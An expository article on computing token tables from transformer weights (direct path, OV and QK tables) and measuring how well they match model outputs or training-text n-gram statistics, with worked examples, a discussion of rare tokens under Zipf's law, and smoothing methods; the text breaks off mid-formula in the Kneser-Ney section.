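# Measuring how well token tables computed from transformer weights match a model's outputs or its training text

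## What a token table is and what it can be compared with

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark, and the model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can handle, typically 50,000 or more. The model computes the probabilities using its weights, which are large matrices of numbers set during training. Multiplying some of these matrices together gives a token table, a new matrix with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. In the simplest token table, rows stand for input tokens, columns stand for output tokens, and each cell holds a score for the column's token coming right after the row's token.

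Token tables are appealing because a researcher can look up the row for "Barack", find a high score under "Obama", and learn something about the model without running any text through it. It is much less clear how well that score reflects what the model does when "Barack" appears in a sentence.

### From tokens to probabilities

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the standard parts. The model first swaps each token for its embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers that forms one row of the embedding matrix $W_E$. This vector starts off the residual stream, a running sum at each position in the text to which every later component adds its output. The components come in layers. An attention head takes a weighted average of the vectors at the current and earlier positions, multiplies it by a matrix and adds the result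 to the stream, so it moves information from one position to another. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at a single position. After the last layer the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the stream into one score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function makes probabilities of them:

$$p_b = \frac{e^{z_b}}{\sum_c e^{z_c}}$$

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were, so only differences between logits matter.

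Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over all positions in the text. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

An n-gram model is an older kind of language model that needs no neural network. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens, and the model predicts the next token from the previous $n-1$ by counting how often each continuation followed them in some body of text. A bigram model uses only the current token, and a unigram model uses only each token's overall frequency.

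### A transformer with no layers

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) starts with a transformer that has no layers. This model only embeds the current token and unembeds it, so its logits are one row of the product $W_E W_U$. (The paper uses column vectors and writes $W_U W_E$, which is the same table with rows and columns swapped.) Because no information moves between positions, the model can at best approximate the bigram log-probabilities.

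Grouping the loss by current token shows why. Let $P(a)$ be the share of the text that token $a$ makes up, $P(b|a)$ the share of its occurrences that token $b$ follows, and $T_a$ the row of the table for $a$. Then

$$L = -\sum_a P(a) \sum_b P(b|a)\, \log \mathrm{softmax}(T_a)_b$$

For each $a$, the inner part of the loss is smallest when the softmax of the row equals the bigram distribution, which means $T_{ab} = \log P(b|a) + c_a$ for any constant $c_a$. A real table cannot fit every row independently, because it has 50,000 rows but its rank is at most $d$, which is usually hundreds or a few thousand. Also, when $b$ never follows $a$, the target is $\log 0$, which no finite score can reach. This is one reason to smooth the counts before any comparison.

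The factor $P(a)$ weights the error in each row by how often that row's token appears. An error in the row of a token that makes up 5% of the text adds 50,000 times as much to the loss as the same error in the row of a token that appears once in a million. So even in the one architecture where the table is the entire model, training only weakly corrects errors in the rows of rare tokens.

The same product appears in every larger transformer as the direct path, which runs from embedding to unembedding and skips all the layers. It is less clear what to compare it with there, because other components also predict parts of the bigram statistics. Elhage and colleagues describe what remains for the direct path as a kind of "residual". They say it seems to help most with pairs that no general grammatical rule covers, such as "Barack" and "Obama".

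### What one attention layer adds

With a single layer of attention heads and no MLP, the logits at position $n$ split into a sum. Write $t_j$ for the token at position $j$, $D = W_E W_U$ for the direct path, and leave out positional information and normalisation:

$$z_n = D_{t_n} + \sum_h \sum_{j \le n} A^h_{nj}\, O^h_{t_j}, \qquad O^h = W_E W^h_{OV} W_U$$

Here $W^h_{OV}$ is the matrix by which head $h$ multiplies the vectors it averages. Each row of the head's OV table, $O^h$, shows how the logits would change if the head put all its attention on that row's token. The attention weights $A^h_{nj}$ come from a second table, the QK table $W_E W^h_{QK} W_E^\top$, which holds a score for every pair of attending and attended tokens. At each position, the head applies a softmax to the scores for the tokens so far, so that the weights add up to one. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single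 OV table has about 2.5 billion entries when the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens.

Together, the two tables describe skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B C" in which an earlier token A and the current token B make C more likely. The QK table governs whether B attends to A, and the OV table governs how attending to A changes the likelihood of C. Because no cell covers all three tokens, a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found such errors frequently in their one-layer models.

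The effect of A in a skip-trigram also depends on the other tokens in the context, and neither table represents this dependence. A head's attention weights add up to one, so when it attends more to other tokens, it attends less to A.

### An example small enough to do by hand

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, "the", "hot" and "dog", with embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The columns of its unembedding matrix, in the same order, are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Each cell of the direct-path table is the dot product of the row token's embedding and the column token's unembedding column. The row for "the" is 0, 2 and 0. Exponentiating these values gives 1, 7.39 and 1, and dividing by their sum, 9.39, gives probabilities of 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11.

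| Current token | Scores for the, hot, dog | Probabilities for the, hot, dog |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0, 2, 0 | 0.11, 0.79, 0.11 |
| hot | 0, 0, 2 | 0.11, 0.11, 0.79 |
| dog | 0, −2, −2 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 |

The row for "dog" has no positive scores, but its prediction is as confident as the other two because only the differences between scores in a row affect the prediction. If "hot" follows "the", the loss at that position is −ln 0.79, or 0.24 nats, and if "dog" follows instead, the loss is 2.24 nats.

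We now add one attention head whose OV matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (−1, 1). Multiplying the embedding of "hot" by this matrix gives (−1, 1), and unembedding that gives the OV row (0, −2, 2). If the current token is "the" and the head puts all its attention on an earlier "hot", the logits become (0, 2, 0) + (0, −2, 2) = (0, 0, 2). The most likely next token changes from "hot" to "dog", which gives the skip-trigram "hot … the dog".

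### Three things to compare a table with

A researcher may publish a token table as a description of what one component adds to the logits, as a description of the full model's next-token predictions, or as evidence that the weights store the statistics of the training text. Each claim requires comparing the table with a different reference: the component's measured output, the model's predicted distribution, and n-gram statistics from the corpus, respectively.

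In the example, the row for "the" reproduces the direct path's output exactly, because the direct path does nothing else. If "hot" follows "the" 79% of the time in the training text, and the other two tokens split the rest evenly, the row also matches the text exactly. But it differs greatly from the full model's output whenever "hot" has already appeared. A table may also fail to match the component it describes. A head in a later layer works on a residual stream that earlier layers have altered, so an OV table built from raw embeddings only approximates what that head does. Some researchers instead use the token's vector after the first MLP, called the effective embedding.

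Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, correlated the surprisals of models from two language model families, GPT-2 and Pythia, with those of a bigram model. Surprisal is minus the log-probability a model gives to the token that occurred. They then set every weight to zero except the embedding, the unembedding and the normalisation parameters, which leaves only the direct path, and recomputed the correlation. For comparison, they fitted a linear map between the embedding and the unembedding, and searched each model for a subnetwork, a subset of the other weights, that would reproduce bigram predictions.

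| Correlation with bigram surprisal | Direct path alone | With a fitted linear map | Best subnetwork | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.305 | 0.615 | 0.964 | 0.690 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.628 | 0.936 | 0.987 | 0.632 |
| GPT-2 small, retrained | 0.680 | 0.921 | 0.987 | 0.680 |

The direct path alone fails to account for bigram statistics, especially in Pythia 160M, even though by construction it accurately describes one path through the model. The fitted map suggests that the embeddings in the other two models contain most of the bigram information, but in a form that the plain product does not reveal. Chang and Bergen found the largest share of their subnetworks' weights in the first MLP layer, which the direct path skips. They trained and evaluated the subnetworks on English web text from the OSCAR corpus, not on Pythia's training data, so some of the shortfall could come from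 the reference.

The last column shows the opposite failure, in which a table matches the text but describes the model poorly. A table that reproduced the bigram surprisals perfectly would correlate with Pythia 1B's own surprisals at only 0.632. The two entries of 0.680 for GPT-2 small don't mean that its direct path and the full model agree with each other, because two series that each correlate at 0.680 with a third can have any correlation between about −0.08 and 1.

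The answer also changes during training. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) followed several architectures from the start of training and found that their predictions first approached unigram frequencies, then bigram probabilities, and then moved away from both. A comparison with corpus bigrams will therefore tend to show a closer match on an early checkpoint than on the finished model.

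Even "the statistics of the training text" can mean more than one thing. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, analysed attention-only transformers whose matrices act directly on the vocabulary, so that the output matrix is itself a token table. They proved that early in training, from a small random start, this matrix stays close to a multiple of

$$\bar B_{ab} = P(a)P(b|a) - P(a)/|V|$$

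where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The first training step shows where this comes from. An untrained model with all scores at zero gives every token the probability $1/|V|$, and the gradient pushes each cell by the difference between the observed and the predicted frequency, multiplied by how often the row's token occurs. What appears is a joint frequency, where the zero-layer argument gave a log-probability, and the two treat rare input tokens very differently. Take two tokens with the same distribution of successors, one of them a thousand times rarer. Their rows of log-probabilities are identical. In $\bar B$ the rarer token's row is a thousand times fainter. The proof covers only an early stretch of training, though Im and colleagues report experiments in which the match lasts beyond it.

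### Zipf's law

This matters for rare tokens because there are a great many of them. Zipf's law states that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the hundredth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the tenth. The linguist George Kingsley Zipf described the pattern in the 1930s, and *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) traces it back to Estoup in 1916. *Frequency-Ordered Tokenization for Better Text Compression* (2026) reports that the ten most common words make up over 20% of all word occurrences in enwik8, a standard sample of English Wikipedia. The law also holds for tokens, at least for English. *Linguistic Laws Meet Protein Sequences* (2024) found that tokens from byte-pair encoding, a common method that builds vocabularies by merging frequent character sequences, follow it well at every vocabulary size tested.

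If Zipf's law held exactly for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the ten most common would make up 26% of the text and the top thousand 66%. The rarer half of the vocabulary would make up 6%. An average over running text would therefore give the rarer half of the table's rows a combined weight of 6%, while an average that counts every vocabulary token once would give them 50%. The same table could score very differently under the two averages.

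Pairs of tokens are sparser still. If tokens followed one another at random with these frequencies in a text of ten billion tokens, a given pair of tokens ranked around 25,000 would be expected to appear about 0.12 times, and roughly 86% of the table's cells would have an expected count below one. Grammar rules out many more pairs in real text. Most cells therefore hold a score for a pair that never occurred in training, and corpus counts provide very little evidence about whether that score is right.

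One response is to leave out the rare tokens. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026), a study of how language models encode unigram frequencies, keeps only the most frequent 70% of tokens because estimates for the rest are poor. That is reasonable for its purpose, and under an exact Zipf's law the dropped tokens would make up about 3% of the text. Applying the same cut to both the rows and the columns of a token table would remove 51% of the cells.

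Whether two rows agree depends on whether their scores, rankings or probabilities should match. The row for "the" has scores of 0, 2 and 0. Doubling every score keeps "hot" on top and keeps a perfect linear relation to the original row, but raises the probability of "hot" from 0.79 to 0.96. Adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. For a table of 50,000 rows, agreement also depends on whether each row should count once or as often as its token appears.

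## Building the table from the weights

The formulas for $D$ and $O^h$ leave out layer normalisation, positional information and biases, and no matrix product can represent an MLP. A table built from a trained model can include some of these components exactly but must approximate others, and an approximation may distort one metric without affecting another.

### Folding in layer normalisation

Most transformers normalise the residual stream whenever a component reads from it, and once more before the unembedding. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's $d$ entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. If $C$ is the matrix that subtracts the mean, $G$ the diagonal matrix of learned weights and $\beta$ the learned bias, a final stream $x$ gives the logits

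$$z = \frac{x\,\tilde W_U}{\sigma(x)} + \beta W_U, \qquad \tilde W_U = C\,G\,W_U$$

Replacing $W_U$ with $\tilde W_U$ is exact, and researchers call it folding. *Further comments*, the technical notes for the interpretability library TransformerLens, derives the same step for every component that reads from the stream. The library's reference page, *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, also lists folding for models that use RMSNorm. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean, so the product for these models must leave out $C$.

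The division by $\sigma(x)$ can't go into the weights because it depends on the text. In a model with no layers, $x$ is just the token's embedding $e_a$, so dividing each row by $\sigma(e_a)$ is exact. Elhage and colleagues do the same for the first attention layer, normalising every embedding once and then ignoring the operation. In a deeper model, the final $\sigma(x)$ is computed from a residual stream that every layer has added to. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports average growth of about 4.5% per layer in GPT2-XL, which compounds to a factor of roughly eight over its 48 layers. A direct-path table that used $\sigma(e_a)$ instead of the final $\sigma(x)$ would therefore overstate its scores about eightfold.

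Since $\sigma(x)$ rescales a whole row by one positive number, an error in it preserves the row's ranking and its correlation with any reference, but changes the probabilities and therefore KL divergence and total variation. No fixed value is right everywhere. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes "entropy neurons", which write vectors that the unembedding maps to zero. These vectors make the model more or less confident by changing the size of the residual stream, without changing the ranking of tokens. A table with a fixed scale omits this effect. Measuring a typical $\sigma$ for each token on real text would help, but rare tokens have few positions to average over, and the table would no longer come from the weights alone.

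The scale also makes tables hard to compare with one another. An OV table involves one $\sigma$ at the head's input and another before the unembedding. Elhage and colleagues warn that, because of this, paths through different layers are not easy to compare.

### Raw or effective embeddings

In *Copy Suppression*, a study of one attention head in GPT-2 small, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) built their tables from effective embeddings. They used only the first MLP's output as each token's embedding, and removed the first layer's attention so that no other token could contribute.

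Part of the motivation is that GPT-2 small uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. If $W_U = W_E^\top$ and we ignore normalisation, the direct-path score for "Obama" after "Barack" is the dot product of their embeddings, so it equals the score for "Barack" after "Obama". A token's score for following itself is the squared length of its embedding, which tends to be large. Some other component must therefore distinguish the two orders, and the first MLP is the earliest one that can do so from the current token alone.

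McDougall and colleagues also tested whether later layers still use the raw embedding. They subtracted it from the stream just after the first MLP and measured the loss on the first 1,024 tokens of 3,000 web documents. The loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. This is good evidence that later layers of GPT-2 small don't use the raw embedding for common tokens, but much weaker evidence for rare ones. Under the exact Zipf's law above, the rarer half of the vocabulary accounts for 6% of positions, so an extra loss of 0.05 nats at each of them would raise the average by only 0.003.

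An effective embedding is still an approximation. In a real sentence, the first MLP's input is the token's embedding plus the first attention layer's output. Because the MLP is nonlinear, a researcher can't compute the effect of each part separately and add the results.

### Positions, biases and dropped paths

GPT-2 adds a position vector $p_n$ to the embedding at position $n$, so the direct path contributes $(e_a + p_n)\tilde W_U$ before scaling. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) keep the position term by giving each position its own row. Their one-layer transformer has 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, so the table has 5,120 rows. They trained it without normalisation or biases, so the products are exact.

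Positions can affect the scores a good deal. In this model, "utions" has the highest score in the row for "IN". When "IN" comes just before the final "E" in "ACETYLCHOLINE", the whole direct path adds only a position row to that row, and " Mrs" has the highest score instead.

Other models use position only when computing attention. Their direct path and OV tables need no positional term, but their QK table does. Rotary embeddings, a widely used method, rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so each distance between two tokens has its own QK table. The table computed without rotation is exact only for a token attending to itself.

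Most biases are easy to handle. A head's attention weights add up to one, so a bias on the vectors it averages adds the same vector to the layer's output at every position, as *Further comments* shows. The bias $\beta W_U$ from the final normalisation likewise adds the same scores to every row of the direct-path table. In a QK table the two biases behave differently. If $q$ and $k$ are the query and key vectors, the score is

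$$(q + b_Q)\cdot(k + b_K) = q\cdot k + b_Q\cdot k + q\cdot b_K + b_Q\cdot b_K$$

The last two terms are the same for every attended token, so the softmax cancels them and the key bias $b_K$ has no effect. The query bias $b_Q$ shifts the scores of different attended tokens by different amounts, so it belongs in the table. McDougall and colleagues left out both biases and found that this changed their results little.

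Choosing which paths to include is usually the largest approximation. In the "ACETYLCHOLINE" example, Turner, Wu and Batson split the logits into contributions from the direct path, the attention heads and the MLP. The top token is " Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for the heads and "ATION" for the MLP. "E" is not the top token for any of them, but it scores fairly high in all three.

An MLP is nonlinear and cannot be written as a product of matrices, so a table that covers one needs a substitute for it. Turner, Wu and Batson trained a transcoder, a wider and sparser network that imitates the MLP's output, and kept its remaining error as a separate term. Another option is to use jet expansions, which replace nonlinear components with truncated Taylor series.

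### Row constants and shared vectors

Two tables can have different entries and make identical predictions. The three-token example from the previous section shows when this happens. The third column below contains each row minus its mean, and the fifth contains each original row plus the vector (2, 0, 0).

| Current token | Original scores | Centred scores | Probabilities for both | Scores plus (2, 0, 0) | New probabilities |
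|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0, 2, 0 | −0.67, 1.33, −0.67 | 0.11, 0.79, 0.11 | 2, 2, 0 | 0.47, 0.47, 0.06 |
| hot | 0, 0, 2 | −0.67, −0.67, 1.33 | 0.11, 0.11, 0.79 | 2, 0, 2 | 0.47, 0.06, 0.47 |
| dog | 0, −2, −2 | 1.33, −0.67, −0.67 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 | 2, −2, −2 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 |

Centring can completely change a comparison without changing the model's predictions. The rows (0, −2, −2) and (2, 0, 0) predict the same thing after "dog", but their cosine similarity is zero. After centring, the rows are identical and their cosine similarity is one. Subtracting the average unembedding column from every unembedding column centres every row of the table. The reference must also be centred. Converting both sides to log-probabilities works too, because it only adds a constant to each row.

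In a QK table, the same freedom means that scores in different attending tokens' rows can't be compared directly. Elhage and colleagues see no clearly right way to normalise across rows.

Adding one vector to every row is a real change. In the example it makes "the" much more likely everywhere. In a table of log-probabilities, a vector of this kind carries the overall token frequencies:

$$\log P(b|a) = \log P(b) + \log \frac{P(b|a)}{P(b)}$$

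The first term is the same in every row, and the second is specific to the pair. The biases also add the same vector to every row, so a table built without them may lack part of the model's frequency information. Subtracting each column's average removes the shared vector, which can be useful for studying specific pairs, but the result no longer predicts the next token and depends on how the average weights the rows.

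### The rank limit

The direct path passes through only $d$ dimensions, so even a perfectly trained table can't match every set of bigram statistics. An OV table is more limited, since its rank is at most the width of the head, often 64. Using effective embeddings doesn't help, because they also have $d$ dimensions.

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) shows how this limit affects predictions. Let $A$ be the matrix of true log-probabilities, with one row per context. For a token table, each context is a single current token. The model only has to match $A$ up to a constant in each row, and adding these constants changes the rank by at most one. So if $d < \mathrm{rank}(A) - 1$, no setting of the weights can match the true probabilities in every context. The three-token example avoids this problem because $A$ has rank at most 3 and $d$ is 2. With 50,000 tokens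 and $d = 768$, the rank of $A$ could be many times larger than the limit. *Sigsoftmax* (2018) adds that a separate output bias can raise the dimension of the reachable scores from $d$ to $d+1$, which makes little difference.

Yang and colleagues argued but could not prove that natural language has high rank. They also point out that n-gram models have no rank limit, since each row of counts can vary independently. A count table can therefore contain detail that no table of rank $d$ could reproduce, and part of the mismatch will come from this limit rather than from how well training went. A researcher can estimate that part by fitting the best possible table of rank $d$ to the same counts and reporting its score as a ceiling.

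The limit's effect depends on the metric. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, show that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability to any precision, whatever the size of the vocabulary. For example, if the unembedding vectors are spaced evenly around a circle, a stream vector pointing at one of them gives that token the highest score, and lengthening the stream vector raises the token's probability towards one. Such a table could pass every test of the top prediction and still be badly wrong about the other tokens' probabilities. It would also be impractical, because with 50,000 tokens on the circle, the top token would need a score of around 600 million to beat its nearest neighbours by 5 nats.

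Full rankings are a harder test because a low-rank output layer makes some rankings impossible, as *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice (2022)* explains. A token whose unembedding vector lies inside the region enclosed by the others can never rank first, although this rarely happens in real models. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities (2019)* notes that the damage from low rank depends on how the distance between distributions is measured, and uses the lowest cross-entropy a given rank allows. That choice matters for rare tokens because cross-entropy also determines where a model with too few dimensions makes its errors.

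### Which cells training neglects

Suppose a table is right everywhere except in one cell, whose score is too high by $\delta$, and let $p = P(b|a)$. The extra loss is

$$P(a)\left[\log(1 - p + p e^{\delta}) - p\delta\right] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(a)\,p(1-p)\,\delta^2$$

where the approximation holds for small $\delta$. The bracket gives the cost in nats each time the row's token appears:

| True probability of the output token | Score 5 too low | Score 5 too high | Score 12 too high |
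|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 2.42 | 7.99 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00004 | 0.0014 | 0.97 |

A rare output token's score can be off by 5 in either direction with almost no effect on the loss. The loss rises sharply only when a score is high enough to make an implausible token plausible. In a rare token's row, the factor $P(a)$ shrinks even that increase. The formula covers one wrong cell at a time. In a common row, the same upward error in thousands of cells at once would raise the loss substantially, because the misplaced probability would add up.

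A cell's score is a poor guide to how much the cell affects the output. Turner, Wu and Batson estimated each cell's effect with the same kind of approximation, using the model's own probabilities. In the row for "IN", the largest score is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Its estimated effect is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most influential cells in the row. Across the row, the median score is about a third of the largest, while the median effect is 10,000 times smaller than the largest.

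They then expanded all 2.9 million of the model's weights into 331 million such table entries. Deleting the least influential 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats. The model is tiny, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have corrected some of these cells, but the formula gives little reason to expect it to correct most of them.

The unembedding may make the problem worse. During training, the corrections to the logits must pass back through $d$ dimensions to reach the rest of the model. Godey and Artzi found that this step removes 95–99% of the gradient's norm in the five model families they measured. What remains still pushes the logit of the token that occurred in the right direction, but much of the rest is noise on the logits of unlikely tokens.

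They also trained a model with $d = 576$ on a language in which every sequence repeats a single symbol. It learned the pattern with small vocabularies but failed with 131,072 symbols. Because they kept the amount of text fixed, each symbol in the larger vocabulary appeared only about 300 times, far less often than in the small ones, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the bottleneck from that of rarity. The practical result for a token table is similar, because both problems affect its rows for rare tokens.

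### Long and short vectors

A direct-path score is the product of the length of the input token's embedding, the length of the output token's unembedding vector, and the cosine of the angle between them. Tokens with long vectors therefore tend to dominate the table's largest cells. McDougall and colleagues note that function words such as "of" and "the" tend to have shorter unembedding vectors than average in GPT-2 small. A reader who looks for large scores may therefore miss some of the most common words in English.

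One correction divides each cell by both lengths. On the diagonal of an OV table it gives a self-copy score,

$$\frac{O^h_{aa}}{\lVert e_a\rVert\,\lVert u_a\rVert}$$

where $u_a$ is the unembedding vector of token $a$. This makes it easier to compare how strongly a head copies different tokens. It works because each cell has one input and one output token. Elhage and colleagues detect copying heads from the eigenvalues of the OV table, and the corresponding eigenvectors mix all the tokens, so there is no single pair of lengths to divide out.

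The correction discards real differences in how much the head changes each token's logit. If two unembedding vectors point the same way and one is twice as long, the head changes the logit of the longer vector's token by twice as much, but the corrected scores are equal. Corrected scores are also no longer logits, so a softmax of them doesn't give the model's probabilities and they don't add up across paths. If length varies with frequency, dividing by it may remove the mismatch that a test on rare tokens should detect. Correcting for length is less of a concern on the input side, because a normalisation before the head already removes most of the embedding's length.

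The lengths of unembedding vectors also depend on centring. In the three-token example, the vector for "the" is (0, 0), so its corrected score would be zero divided by zero, even though the model gives "the" a probability of 0.79 after "dog". Subtracting the average unembedding vector leaves every prediction the same but changes the lengths from 0, 2 and 2 to 0.94, 1.49 and 1.49. Anyone using the correction should centre first and keep the uncorrected table for testing predictions.

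### Memory and sampling

A table for 50,000 tokens takes 10 gigabytes at four bytes per cell, and the OV tables of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would take 1.44 terabytes. Elhage and colleagues recommend keeping the matrices in factored form, split at the narrowest point. For a head 64 dimensions wide, the two factors take about 26 megabytes together. Some properties of the full table can be computed directly from the factors, such as its eigenvalues: a table $AB$ has the same non-zero eigenvalues as $BA$, which is 64 by 64.

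Such shortcuts need checking. Elhage and colleagues report in a correction to their paper that their code wrongly applied a similar swap to the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared cells). The mistake hid some interactions between heads in one diagram. The identity $\lVert AB\rVert_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}(A^\top A\,B B^\top)$ gives a correct shortcut that also needs only small matrices.

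Most comparisons work row by row, so a program doesn't need to store the whole table. It can compute 1,000 rows at a time, which takes 200 megabytes, score them against the reference and discard them. Sampling is worthwhile when there are many heads or training checkpoints to compare, or when each row of the reference requires running the model on text. Sampling rows is better than sampling columns because a row's probabilities depend on all of its scores.

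The sampling method matters as much as the sample size. A uniform random sample of 1,000 rows from 50,000 would most likely include none of the ten most common tokens. If token frequencies follow Zipf's law exactly, a random sample of 1,000 positions in running text would contain about 260 occurrences of those ten tokens and only about 60 of tokens from the rarer half of the vocabulary. Sampling a fixed number of rows from each frequency band covers both common and rare tokens, and the researcher can then weight the bands to estimate the average over rows or over text positions.

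## Building the reference from the training text

Testing a table against the training text requires three kinds of count: $C(a)$, the number of times token $a$ occurs; $C(a,b)$, the number of times $b$ comes directly after $a$; and $N$, the total number of tokens. These counts give at least four different statistics for each cell, and a table can match one of them closely but be far from the others.

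### Four statistics from the same counts

Suppose a text of a billion tokens contains "of" 25 million times, "the" 50 million times and "of the" 6 million times. It also contains "Burkina" and "Faso" 1,000 times each, and "Burkina Faso" 960 times. If each word is a single token, the four statistics are:

| Statistic | Formula | "of the" | "Burkina Faso" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint frequency | $C(a,b)/N$ | 0.006 | 0.00000096 |
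| Conditional probability | $C(a,b)/C(a)$ | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| Log-probability | $\log\, C(a,b)/C(a)$ | −1.43 | −0.04 |
| Pointwise mutual information (PMI) | $\log\, C(a,b)\,N/(C(a)\,C(b))$ | 1.57 | 13.77 |

PMI compares how often a pair of tokens occurs with how often it would occur if the two tokens were independent. "Of the" occurs 4.8 times as often as it would by chance, and "Burkina Faso" 960,000 times as often. The joint frequency of "of the" is 6,250 times that of "Burkina Faso", but the other three statistics are higher for "Burkina Faso".

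PMI is also very sensitive to single occurrences. If two tokens each occur only once in this text and happen to be adjacent, their PMI is 20.7, the highest possible value. Researchers often avoid this by setting a minimum count, which removes rare tokens from the test.

### Which statistic a logit table should match

A table meant to predict the next token by itself, as in the zero-layer model, should match the log-probability up to a constant for each row. PMI is the log-probability minus $\log P(b)$, which varies by column, so the softmax of a PMI row is not the next-token distribution. In the example, a rare token that follows "of" at ten times its usual rate has a PMI of 2.3 and would outrank "the".

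Other training methods lead to other statistics. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, analysed a method from the word2vec software that gives each word two vectors. It trains the dot product $x$ of two words' vectors to be high for pairs found near each other in text, and low for random pairs, of which it draws $k$ for every real one. For a single pair, training maximises

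$$C(a,b)\log\sigma(x) + k\,\frac{C(a)\,C(b)}{N}\log\sigma(-x), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $C(a,b)$ now counts pairs within a few words of each other. Setting the derivative to zero gives $x = \mathrm{PMI}(a,b) - \log k$, provided the vectors have enough dimensions for every pair to take its own value. The method draws the random words in proportion to their frequency, so a common word needs more real pairs to reach the same score. Levy and Goldberg found that a related method, noise-contrastive estimation, leads to the log-probability minus $\log k$. In both cases one constant applies to the whole table, whereas a softmax allows a different constant in every row.

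PMI can still be the right reference for part of a transformer. If the output biases already supply the overall token frequencies, the rest of the model only has to add the PMI. An attention head's OV table also holds changes to the logits, so something like PMI suits it better than a log-probability. The counts should cover pairs at the distances over which the head attends, since adjacent pairs may have little to do with what it learned.

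Log joint frequency, log-probability and PMI differ only by terms that are constant along a row or a column. Subtracting every row's mean and then every column's mean therefore makes the three identical. A comparison after this step can't show whether the table has the overall token frequencies right.

Joint frequency without the logarithm gives common words far more weight. Im and colleagues tested their theory of early training on a three-layer model whose vocabulary was the 3,000 most common words in a set of children's stories. With a low learning rate, the cosine similarity between the output matrix and the centred joint frequencies never fell below 0.998. If word frequencies followed Zipf's law exactly and all rows were equally peaked, the ten most common words would account for 94% of the sum of squared entries in such a matrix, and the rarer half of the vocabulary for 0.02%. The result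 is strong evidence of a match for common words, but the rows for rare words could be almost entirely wrong with little effect on the similarity.

### Zero counts

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) counted bigrams in a large sample of educational web text, which they split into tokens with GPT-2's tokeniser. They found about 130 million distinct pairs, so about 95% of the table's 2.5 billion cells have a count of zero and no finite log-probability. About three quarters of the pairs they found occurred five times or fewer.

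Leaving out the empty cells hides every high score given to a pair that never occurs in the training text. In Turner, Wu and Batson's tiny model, a comparison restricted to observed pairs would skip the cell for "IN" and "utions", which had the highest score in its row.

Setting the PMI of unseen pairs to zero is also common, but Levy and Goldberg point out that it is inconsistent. If two tokens each occur 100,000 times in a billion tokens, we would expect them to co-occur ten times by chance. Their PMI would be −2.3 if they co-occurred once, but would rise to zero if they never did. Replacing every negative PMI with zero fixes the inconsistency but discards all information about which pairs are unlikely.

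Smoothing instead gives every unseen pair a small positive probability. The simplest method, add-alpha smoothing, adds a constant $\alpha$ to every count:

$$P(b|a) = \frac{C(a,b) + \alpha}{C(a) + \alpha|V|}$$

Adding a constant $\alpha$ to every count can work well with a small vocabulary. *Masked diffusion as random sequential adsorption* (2026) uses $\alpha = 0.01$ for a table of 27 characters estimated from about a million characters of Shakespeare. With 50,000 tokens, the same $\alpha$ adds 500 imaginary occurrences to every row. These make up 0.05% of the total in a row with a million real occurrences, but 96% in a row with 20.

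Other methods fall back on how common the output token is overall. Peto (1994), in *A Comparison of Two Smoothing Methods for Word Bigram Models*, compared two of them on two million words of Canadian parliamentary debates. One mixes the bigram and unigram frequencies using weights fitted to held-out text. The other, due to David MacKay, adds $\alpha$ imaginary occurrences to each row and shares them out according to a fitted distribution $m$:

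$$P(b|a) = \frac{C(a,b) + \alpha m_b}{C(a) + \alpha}$$

The two were about equally accurate. If $m$ is close to the unigram distribution, a row with little data stays close to that distribution, and a row with plenty of data follows its own counts.

Backoff methods use the shorter context only where the longer one has no count. In Stupid Backoff, an observed pair scores $C(a,b)/C(a)$ and an unseen pair scores $0.4\,P(b)$ (Magnusson, Smith and Koh, 2026, *The Count*). The observed scores in a row already add up to one, so adding the unseen pairs brings the total above one. Dividing each score by the row's total makes the row add up to one and only shifts its logarithms by a constant.

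Kneser-Ney smoothing subtracts a discount $\eta$ between 0 and 1 from every observed count and redistributes what it removes. In the bigram case,

$$P(b|a) = \frac{\max(C(a,b)-\eta,\,0)}{C(a)} + \frac{\eta\, s(a)}{C(a)}\cdot\frac{r(b)}{M}$$

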